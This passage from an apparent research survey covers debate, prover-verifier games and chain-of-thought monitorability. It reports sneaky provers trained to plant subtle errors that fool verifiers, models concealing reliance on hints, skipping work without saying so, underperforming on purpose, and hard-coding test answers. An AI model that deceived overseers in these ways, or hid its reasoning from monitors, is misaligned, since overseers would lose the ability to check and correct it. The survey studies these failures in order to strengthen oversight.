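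Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability only so that honest provers can win. An estimator can still defeat a false argument that is unstable, but the protocol also rejects true arguments that are less stable than the chosen ρ allows. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example, since one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having provers write mathematical subclaims in Lean and reserving debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

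The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so it means that training by debate rewards correct answers but doesn't ensure that a judge can tell who is right in a particular debate. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors on the corrected paper of July 2026.

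### What debate experiments have found about length

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people judge debates about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story, argued for different answers to a question about it and supported their arguments with quotations, which a program checked against the text. Each debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument and 900 words in total.

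The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. They were right 78% of the time when a single model argued for one answer and that answer was wrong half the time. In earlier work, people who could read the stories scored 89% on a similar but slightly harder set of questions. The transcript was therefore almost as useful as the story, though it was much shorter.

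Khan and colleagues also varied length directly in a preliminary experiment with 32 questions and 578 judgements, comparing arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Over three rounds, the judge read roughly 500 to 650 words with the shorter arguments and 1,800 to 2,100 with the longer ones. Accuracy in debates stayed between 86% and 92% across their experiments with GPT-4 models, despite changes in word limits, prompts and models. Length probably had no large effect, but 32 questions are too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

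Of the sixteen judges who filled in a questionnaire shortly before that experiment, nine said longer arguments were easier to judge and six said length made no difference. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that these answers don't mean the judges were more accurate on longer arguments.

Khan and colleagues found that model judges had a clear bias towards longer arguments, even when those arguments were worse, and imposed word limits for this reason. In a tournament where debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo tended to prefer the longer arguments.

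Extra rounds didn't help model judges either. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions, and accuracy was highest after one or two. With more rounds, GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. Removing the debaters' own words helped much more. GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate when it saw only quotations, less accurate when it also saw arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The judge could rely on the quotations, but the dishonest debater had more opportunity to mislead it in the prose around them. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only when they let people verify something.

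Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of the 12% of debates in which human judges made mistakes. In 67% of these, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 25%, the judge had misread or overlooked something, and in 9% the debate was confusing. Even a perfectly careful judge would have made most of these mistakes, because the honest debater hadn't quoted the decisive evidence.

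In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used model judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with 128 questions from each. Changing the number of turns had little effect on accuracy. Debate beat a single persuader on every task. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was at most slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. These judges were much weaker than current models, which may make better use of a long exchange.

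Experiments with human debaters have had conflicting results on whether debate helps, and length may be one reason. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave judges five minutes for each question and found no significant benefit. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues let the judge decide when to end the debate and found a significant benefit. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Michael and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the length of their debates. But it could also have come from other changes, since Michael and colleagues' judges could ask questions and couldn't read the story at all, whereas Parrish and colleagues' judges could read it briefly.

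In Michael and colleagues' experiment, debates between people took significantly fewer rounds than any other setting. Skilled debaters may get to the point sooner. The judges also chose when to stop, so they may have stopped as soon as they felt sure.

More rounds may also affect the debaters. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) includes a small test of 28 debates among five models, with four rounds instead of the usual three. The debaters' average confidence in winning rose from 49.7% at the start to 58.6% in their closing statements. Only one side can win, so the average should have stayed at 50%. The test didn't measure whether judges became more accurate. The overconfidence is a bad sign for prover-estimator debate, which depends on good probability estimates, although predicting a win is a different task from estimating whether a subclaim is true.

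None of these experiments isolates length. Longer arguments could include more evidence, and extra rounds gave both sides more chances to reply. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give judges the same evidence and objections in a short and a long version. They would also need harder material to test obfuscated arguments. A debater who can search a 7,000-token story can often find the sentence that refutes a false claim, but the honest players in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates could not search for a refutation this way.

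## Training models to write solutions a weaker checker can verify

In a debate, the judge reads only the disputed part of a long argument. Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify from start to finish. The checker has to reject wrong solutions even from a model trained to fool it, so developers train the two against each other in a *prover-verifier game*.

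### The game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. The verifier is trained to answer correctly, and the prover is trained to argue for "yes", whatever the truth. In one test, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If the image had no plus, the prover sent the location that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it. A message of two numbers was enough because the verifier could check that location in the image.

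If the prover has to commit to a strategy first, the verifier can adapt to any information in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that contain none. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, the prover can do no better against a good verifier than to send real evidence whenever it exists. They proved that this version of the game is at equilibrium exactly when the verifier's method is complete and sound. Verifiers trained with provers that always cooperated were easy to deceive.

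Kirchner and colleagues adapted the game to written solutions of maths problems. In their definition, a verifier v reads a problem x and a solution, and outputs 1 to accept or 0 to reject. A prover π is *checkable* by v if two conditions hold for every problem:

- Completeness: π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: if any prover π′ from the same model family writes an incorrect solution π′(x), then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

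The phrase "from the same model family" makes soundness a weaker requirement than in the theory of interactive proofs, where the verifier has to withstand any prover. Here the verifier only has to withstand models of the same size and design as the one whose answers it checks, so a stronger model might still fool it.

### One round of training

One language model plays both kinds of prover. Its prompt tells it either to be *helpful* and write correct solutions or to be *sneaky* and write wrong ones that look right. A smaller language model is the verifier. Both learn from grade-school word problems with known answers, which Kirchner and colleagues supplemented with 100,000 machine-written ones. The prover trains on half of the problems and the verifier on the other half.

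Each round starts with the verifier. It reads solutions from the original prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones from each, and learns to give each solution a score V. For a correct solution z⁺ and an incorrect solution z⁻ to the same problem, the main part of its loss is

−log σ(V(z⁺) − V(z⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the correct solution's score is 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it is 2 points lower. A small additional term keeps the scores close to zero.

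The prover then trains against this fixed verifier. It takes on one of its roles and writes a batch of solutions to a problem, and each solution's reward depends on how far its score is above the batch average. Suppose four solutions score 3, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 1, so the top-scoring solution is 2 points above it. In the helpful role, that solution gets a reward of 2 if its answer is right and −2 if it is wrong. The signs are reversed in the sneaky role. The other three solutions get −1 each, whether right or wrong.

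A correct but unconvincing solution therefore earns no more than a wrong one, which departs from the theory. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that always put the prover's role first, so a helpful prover earned more for any correct solution than for any wrong one, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different writing styles, which let the verifier score well by recognising the style without learning to find mistakes.

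The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Both models then return to their original weights, and only the solutions carry over, as extra training data for the next verifier. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round should therefore fail in the next. The sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find a new one.

### What people could check in 45 seconds

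For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same prover only to get the right answer. They then asked 75 people to judge solutions from several stages of both kinds of training. People had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The main study collected 15,983 judgements, excluding those from four people whose results looked like guessing. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the heavily trained correctness-only model as on less optimised ones. They were also slower, and their accuracy fell most on problems that the model often got wrong.

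The experiment doesn't show that brevity harms legibility, because the correctness-only prover's solutions got longer during training. The prover began to solve each problem in several different ways, and its text became largely unintelligible only later. By about 8,000 training steps, solutions were running into the maximum length, which caused a sharp drop in accuracy.

It doesn't show that length harms legibility either, because the late solutions were both long and garbled. But the time limit would have put long solutions at a disadvantage even if they were clearly written. A person who reads 240 words a minute can read 180 words in 45 seconds, and the instructions told people to guess from what they had read if time ran out. Without a limit, a longer solution that reached the same answer by a second method might have helped them.

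Some of the errors may also reflect how the study defined a correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but asked people to judge whether the whole solution was valid. Anyone who rejected a nonsensical solution with the right final answer would apparently have been marked wrong, and the correctness-only model produced many such solutions.

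People did much better with the helpful prover. Over successive rounds of checkability training, they judged its solutions more accurately and quickly, and by the end they did as well with them as with the original model's solutions. These people took no part in the training, so what the prover learned from a small verifier carried over to human readers.

### How long the checkable solutions were

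Kirchner and colleagues give sample solutions but no average lengths. OpenAI shows three correct solutions to the same problem, in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The original model's solution is about 20 words long. The helpful prover's is about 90 words after the first round of training and about 70 after the fifth.

The 20-word version gives Shawna's age as 3² = 9 and never mentions Aliya. Squaring works only because Aliya is 3 and Shawna is three times her age. If Aliya were 4, the same method would give 16 instead of the correct 12. The later versions state each fact from the problem before using it, so a reader can see where every number comes from. Between the first and fifth rounds, the solution lost phrases such as "From the problem description" but kept all its steps.

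The game may explain little of the jump from 20 words to 90. The original model imitated a few worked examples, while checkability training used a prompt for a detailed solution that explained every step. Testing how the verifier's score affects length would require keeping the prompt fixed and comparing average lengths over many problems. It would also help to train a correctness-only model with a length limit, since people could judge its solutions without running out of time.

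### How the mistakes changed

In the early rounds, the sneaky prover's solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. For one problem, about a student taking three exams, the prover added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33.

A solution from a later round calculates how much two flatmates should each pay for paint. It correctly adds up the areas of three rooms to get 1,150 square feet, then divides by the 400 square feet a gallon covers and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. So the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. Every other step is right, so someone who checks a few lines at random will probably miss the mistake.

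In later rounds, some mistakes were no longer in the arithmetic. A sneaky solution from the first round to the problem about Shawna's father contained the error 5 × 9 = 36. Two rounds later, the sneaky prover gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, but Shawna's age should be 3 × 3. However clearly the solution sets out its steps, a reader has to go back to the problem to notice the mistake.

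To measure the change, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate short portions of the sneaky solutions. The average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, which is consistent with a single bad step among good ones. But not every late solution was subtle. One from the same round as the paint example includes the claim that November has 11 days.

People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, but this result comes from a weaker pilot study. Its ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their accuracy.

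### Why the verifier has to be the right size

Most of these results come from a verifier pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training went similarly with verifiers pretrained with up to about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but it failed with the smallest and largest verifiers.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover's solutions degenerated. Its solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens by repeatedly promising to define "useful concepts" and "useful notations", then gives the father's age as 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to follow even simple arithmetic, in which case the prover can raise its score only through superficial features of the text, as it did here with padding.

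When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself. A strong verifier may also be able to work out the answer without the prover's explanation, in which case training does little to make the explanation clear. They caution that with better settings, training might have worked at either extreme of verifier size.

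Within the workable range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues used three different rewards to train new sneaky provers against the finished verifiers. After the first round, none of these provers fooled a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within 8,000 steps. Two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the later rounds against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

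### The legibility tax and a separate translator

According to OpenAI, the helpful prover achieved only half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% and 80%, respectively, a difference called the legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write checkable solutions, because their model had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. Exploring several approaches may help a model find an answer, but it makes the text harder to check. They suggested letting one model solve the problem by any method and training another to turn its working into a readable justification.

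To build this system, Kim and Lee first train a *solver* to give correct answers and then freeze it. A *translator* rewrites each of the solver's solutions but must keep the final answer, even if it is wrong. A sneaky translator, which has access to the right answer, writes a convincing argument for a different one. The verifier learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, as before.

Kim and Lee change the definition of checkability slightly. Kirchner and colleagues' version of completeness requires the prover to solve every problem. Kim and Lee object that a model may get some problems wrong and still write perfectly checkable solutions to the others, so they require only that the verifier accept the correct solutions. When the solver is wrong, their reward penalizes the translator for an above-average verifier score, so the translator isn't trained to make mistakes as persuasive as possible.

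They tested the system on 1,024 grade-school problems, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so making solutions checkable sacrificed almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary prover probably exaggerates the benefit, because that prover had to write its checkable solution without any rough working first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may be another main cause of its low score. The translator also uses more computing time, because the system has to generate a second long text.

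Kim and Lee measured whether the translations kept the answer, which was easier than testing whether people could check them. They didn't test that, and their own example gives reason to doubt that people could. In the example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The untrained translator takes nearly 200 words, including remarks such as "This is the problem we are trying to solve." After eight rounds of training, the translation is about half as long. Kim and Lee say that it "gets straight to the point", and that translations generally became "more structured and shorter".

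But the shorter translation also drops a step. It gives yesterday's figure as 42 and today's as 3 × 42 = 126, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the sum 42 + 126. The sneaky translator's solution from the same round has the same two steps and gives 126 as the answer. A reader who checked only the written steps would find more support for 126, which is wrong, than for 168.

A reader can easily fill this gap, and perhaps the verifier could too. The translator was prompted to explain every step and avoid logical leaps, but its reward depended on the verifier's score and the final answer. If the verifier doesn't need a step, or doesn't detect that it is missing, the translator isn't rewarded for including it. On a harder problem, the verifier might be able to fill in a missing step that a human reader can't.

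### Harder problems

Grade-school maths is an easy test because a weak verifier can follow most of the steps and the final answer is a number. In *Beyond Correctness*, Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) trained models on competition maths with a simpler reward. They cut off the model's solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through and asked a second model, usually a smaller one, to finish it. The first model earned most of its reward if the second model reached the right answer.

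The extra demand did not reduce the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 77.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 76.2% after training for correctness alone, and 14.8% instead of 11.6% on a harder set. A Llama model did lose accuracy, scoring 45.0% instead of 50.0%. Late in correctness-only training, solutions became less useful to the smaller model even while accuracy held steady, which fits what Kirchner and colleagues saw with human readers. But Lee and colleagues did not use a sneaky prover, and a solution that is easy to continue may still contain mistakes that are hard to find.

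*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) looked at both properties and also recorded length. It used 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models working on competition maths, law-school logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. Models don't write these traces for a reader. Small models received the start of each trace and tried to finish the problem. The shortest traces averaged 686 tokens and the longest 5,716. Models that wrote longer traces tended to help the small models more (correlation 0.68). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote fairly short traces and ranked second to last for helpfulness.

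Length didn't fully explain which models' traces were most helpful. The ranking stayed broadly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, and the model with the shortest traces came seventh of the 12. They also asked small models to judge whether whole traces were correct. On maths problems with planted errors, the small models raised fewer false alarms about traces from the more helpful models. The correlation was 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for length. These comparisons are between existing models, so they don't show what effect lengthening a particular model's solutions would have.

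On the science questions, the relationship disappeared after the adjustment for length. Roytburg and colleagues think the small models lacked the facts they needed. A reader can redo a written-out calculation, but writing out a claim about how a chemical reacts doesn't make it easier to check for someone who knows no chemistry.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the same limit in much stronger models. Without any special training, a prover defended its answers to science questions against a verifier's challenges. On chemistry questions, every answer the prover defended without revision was correct, even though the verifier, GPT-5.4-mini, was much smaller. Verifiers could catch contradictions and invalid steps without expertise, but they had more trouble when the prover confidently stated a false fact, because there was no faulty step to find.

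Zhang and colleagues used the same set-up to test deliberate deception. In two tests, they told the prover to defend wrong answers, and the verifier rejected most of its defences. These provers were only following instructions, so a prover trained to deceive might succeed more often. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers became subtle by training against the verifier's score.

Checking programs is a harder test, and the text under review stays the same length. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini judged whether Python programs met their specifications. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, verifiers that could question a prover were about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. Some of that advantage came from a flaw in the training, which used only the verifier's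 correct guesses and made the lone verifier reject too many programs. Adding the true answers to the training data made the lone verifier much more accurate.

A correct final answer doesn't reliably show that the reasoning in a full mathematical proof is valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that models trained only on final answers often write invalid proofs and accept proofs with obvious flaws. It describes training a verifier to find faults without a reference solution, then using it to train a proof writer. The resulting model revises each proof until it can find nothing more to fix, and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But the model was checking its own proofs, and a proof that satisfies a strong checker can still leave gaps that a weaker checker can't fill.

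## Length pressure on the reasoning that models write before they answer

Prover-verifier training shapes the solutions a model gives readers. Most current models also write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, while working towards an answer. Traces can run to tens of thousands of words, so developers have good reason to shorten them. Overseers have reason to worry about this, because they use traces to learn what a finished argument leaves out.

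### What a trace can tell an overseer

Unlike an argument, which is evidence about its conclusion, a trace is mainly evidence about the model that wrote it. Suppose a model has to write a program that passes some tests, and it explains the program sensibly in its final message. If it wrote in its trace that the tests only try three inputs, so storing three answers will do, that sentence is enough for the overseer to catch it cheating, even if the rest of the trace is muddled.

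Traces can contain such remarks because training, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, rewards the final answer and shapes the trace only indirectly, through its contribution to that answer. The paper concludes that a trace may hold information that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave, but there is no guarantee that it will. Unlike a proof checker, which can reject a proof with a missing step, an overseer can't tell from a trace alone whether the model wrote down everything that influenced it.

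Deleting a failed attempt from a proof saves the reader time and loses nothing, but deleting one from a model's reasoning trace might remove evidence that the model was guessing.

### Scoring a monitor

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can predict a given property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes and does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the results of the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, notes that a more capable monitor raises monitorability and a model with more obscure traces lowers it.

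OpenAI's measure multiplies two rates. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. Suppose a hint changed a model's answer in 100 runs and made no difference in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the first hundred and clears 90 of the second scores

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

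A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25. Averaging the two rates instead of multiplying them would have given 0.5 to the monitor that flags everything. In the step-error model's notation, the score is d(1 − f).

Nobody can tell which answers a hint caused. If a model picks answer C in 20% of runs without the hint and 70% with it, the hint caused about 50 of every 70 C answers, and the model would have given the other 20 anyway. A monitor that flags only 71% of the C answers may have caught every answer the hint caused, so the measure adjusts the true positive rate.

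Chance can also distort monitorability scores. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes running each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. A hint that does nothing will still seem to have some effect about half the time, and the monitor is then expected to find an influence that isn't there. In a test of whether monitors can spot a model underperforming on purpose, this made monitorability seem to drop late in training, when the model was hardly underperforming at all. Guan and colleagues now use 18 of the 30 runs to decide whether a hint had a real effect and the other 12 to score the monitor.

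### Longer traces are usually easier to monitor

OpenAI's suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds. *Intervention* tests change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. *Process* tests use problems with only a few valid solutions. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to work out which steps the model took. *Outcome-property* tests concern a measurable property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

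In almost every setting, monitors that could read the trace did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answer. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also tried asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. This helped most when the original trace was short. The monitor learned more from the new trace that the model wrote before replying than from the reply itself.

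A developer can also get longer traces by choosing a smaller model. OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal ability. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A larger network does more computation for each token it writes, so it has more capacity for reasoning that doesn't appear in the trace. Choosing the smaller model requires extra computation and slightly lowers ability, which OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

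None of this shows what happens when developers train a model to write less. OpenAI compared the same model at different effort settings, whereas a length penalty changes the model. Training might remove repetition and leave all the evidence in a shorter trace. It might remove remarks that don't help the model get the right answer, such as an admission about a hint. Or the model might learn to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. All three could produce traces of the same length.

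In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on hints, models disclosed the hint more often when their reasoning was shorter. One plausible reason is that building a separate case for an answer takes more words than going straight to it from the hint.

Longer traces don't necessarily contain more information either. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a reward that pushed a model to write longer traces when it was getting many answers wrong. After enough training, the model lengthened its traces on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches.

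### What a length penalty rewards

Arora and Zanette studied a length penalty in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), and a replication in 2026 used this version:

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z)).

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The standardised length z is how many standard deviations longer an attempt is than the average correct attempt at the same problem. The function σ, which also appeared in the verifier's loss, turns any z into a number between 0 and 1.

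Suppose the correct attempts average 1,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 200, and α is 0.4.

| Length of a correct attempt | z | σ(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | −2 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 800 tokens | −1 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1,200 tokens | 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

A wrong answer gets no reward and a right one gets more than 0.6 at any length, so a short wrong answer never scores higher than a long right one. But the model can still raise its expected reward by accepting a greater risk of error in exchange for brevity. Cutting an attempt from 1,200 tokens to 800 raises the expected reward as long as the chance of being right stays above about 79% of what it was. The average length also falls as the model's attempts get shorter, so the pressure continues even after the model has become brief.

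The formula rewards keeping text only when the model needs it to answer correctly. Mentioning a hint might take 20 tokens. Dropping that sentence slightly raises the model's reward, and so does dropping 20 tokens of "let me check that once more" if the check wasn't needed.

### Mentioning a hint or relying on it

In the experiments on disclosure, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, first on its own and then with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. They keep only the runs in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether it discloses the hint in its reasoning trace.

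Arora and Zanette searched the traces for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", and reported that penalised models disclosed hints less often. The 2026 replication used an AI judge instead, which counted a trace only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. The two methods treat one common kind of trace differently:

| What the trace contains before the model answers C | Keyword search | Judge |
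|---|---|---|
| No reference to the professor | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| The professor thinks it's C, but I should work it out for myself | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
| The professor would know, so it's probably C | Disclosed | Disclosed |

The replicators applied both methods to Arora and Zanette's penalised models. With the keyword search, they largely reproduced the original result, but only after trying several positions for the hint in the prompt. The hint's position affected the numbers considerably. With the judge, disclosure rose as the penalty got stronger, and it also rose in two other small models that the replicators trained.

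Both results can be true of the same traces. For example, 60 of 100 traces might mention the hint, 20 of them as a reason. If a penalty leaves 45 that mention it, 30 of them as a reason, disclosure falls from 60% to 45% when every mention counts, but rises from 20% to 30% when only mentions as a reason count.

An overseer who wants to know why the model chose C should care more about reliance on the hint than about mentions of it. The trace in the middle row of the table is arguably worse than one that never mentions the hint, because it would lead a trusting reader to rule the hint out. A suspicious monitor might still find the mention useful, so the keyword count has some value.

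The shorter length of the traces explained only part of the increase. Among traces of similar length, those from penalised models relied openly on the hint more often, and the replicators estimated that the change in length left 59% of the increase unexplained for the strongest penalty on one model. Penalised models were also more likely to answer yes when asked afterwards whether the hint had mattered, even when judging a trace written by the unpenalised model. The replicators couldn't explain why a penalty applied to maths problems would have this effect, and all their models were small, so the same effect can't be assumed in a frontier model.

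### Shortcuts that don't appear in the trace

In the same replication, the researchers gave a model a text of about 2,500 tokens with a single spelling mistake and asked how many mistakes it contained. Before training with a length penalty, the model recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 84% after the training. In half of its wrong answers, it had considered the text a paragraph at a time and found no mistake. It went back to reciting word by word when told to go step by step.

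With 100 runs for each model, that difference could partly be chance. But it shows a kind of shortening that the reader can notice, because a trace that covers each paragraph in one sentence plainly doesn't include a check of every word.

A programming task was worse in this respect. The model had to move one function out of a larger piece of code and return all the code. Penalised models often made the change and then stopped, leaving out the functions that came later. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later function also needed editing, the models included it. This suggests they were skipping only code they would have copied unchanged. A user might forgive that, but an AI judge reading the traces found no sign that the models had decided to skip anything.

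### Different kinds of length pressure

Arora and Zanette's formula is only one way to make traces shorter. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three methods on three small models:

- *ThinkPrune* cuts every attempt off at a fixed length before marking it. Attempts that are already short enough get no further push.
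- *L1* puts a target length in the prompt and deducts points for missing it in either direction.
- A *group length penalty* rewards correct attempts for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

Researchers trained models on competition maths, then tested whether a monitor reading only the reasoning trace could tell what had influenced the model's answer. In one test, the model had information about a user's opinions and might adjust its advice to suit them. Monitorability never fell by more than 0.08, although some traces were 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces began by summarising the user's views and connected the advice to them.

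The other test used medical questions with a misleading sentence added, for example that most of the doctor's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was L1 training with a target of 512 tokens, which lowered the scores of all three models by more than 0.2, including one from 0.87 to 0.62.

The loss of monitorability depended more on how far training had shortened a model's traces from their original length (a correlation of 0.68) than on how short the traces ended up. One model trained with L1 wrote longer traces than a different model trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 for monitorability against the other's 0.83. A developer therefore can't set one safe token count for every model.

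Lewis-Lim and colleagues read the traces to see what had happened to the evidence. After training, one model often left out the misleading sentence. Among the answers that followed the sentence's suggestion, the share in which the monitor classified the sentence as ignored rose from 6% to 40%. Another model mentioned the sentence but used it to support a medical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would probably count these traces as disclosures because they still mention the sentence.

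That is hard to reconcile with the replication, in which penalised models relied on hints more openly. Both studies included a version of the same model, Qwen3-4B, and the replicators shortened its output to as little as 15% of the original, so heavy compression doesn't explain the disagreement by itself. The type of penalty or hint probably matters too. Earlier results were also mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from penalising word count, while Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks.

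Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured *faithfulness*, which they define as how much a trace helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. If an observer is right 60% of the time without the trace and 70% with it, the trace has added 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, a score of 25%. This score fell significantly in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training. The drop came mainly from the models becoming less consistent, rather than from missing text, because a trace can't help an observer predict an answer that changes from one run to the next.

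For example, one model originally predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. After L1 training, it predicted diabetes in 91% of runs for patients in that range, about half of runs for prediabetic patients and a quarter for patients with normal glucose. In its traces, it still described raised glucose as the main risk factor. Restoring the deleted words wouldn't help an overseer, because the model's predictions no longer reliably follow the reasoning in its traces.

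Some training shortened traces without making them less faithful. The group penalty shortened one model's traces by 65% and raised its faithfulness score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

### Readable but incomplete

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose a check that takes less computing than testing monitors with planted hints, which takes a lot. A language model scores each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and again for coverage. *Legibility* is whether the person who asked the question could follow the text. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer.

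Scoring legibility and coverage separately matters for short traces. To test the scoring, Emmons and colleagues took a good trace about balancing a chemical reaction and gradually removed the working until only a statement of intent to solve the problem remained. That statement was clear but contained none of the reasoning. Conversely, a trace in a language the user can't read gets 0 for legibility but can get 4 for coverage if a translation would supply every step. Neither score penalises a trace for being long-winded or for exploring wrong approaches.

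A missing step is harmless if the monitor can supply it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that can do basic multiplication can still follow the trace. Coverage requires only that the reader not have to add any non-trivial steps, so the same short trace could get different scores with different readers.

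High scores for both don't mean that the trace gives the real reason for an answer. In one of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' medical questions, the misleading sentence claimed that doctors most often chose cyproheptadine, which was wrong. The original model's trace cited that sentence as the reason for its answer. The model trained with the 512-token target chose the same drug, but its trace presented a clinical case for it. A rater could reasonably give that trace good marks for coverage because it is readable and leads to the answer, even though it leaves out what actually changed the model's answer. Emmons and colleagues wouldn't have scored this trace, because they included only correct answers.

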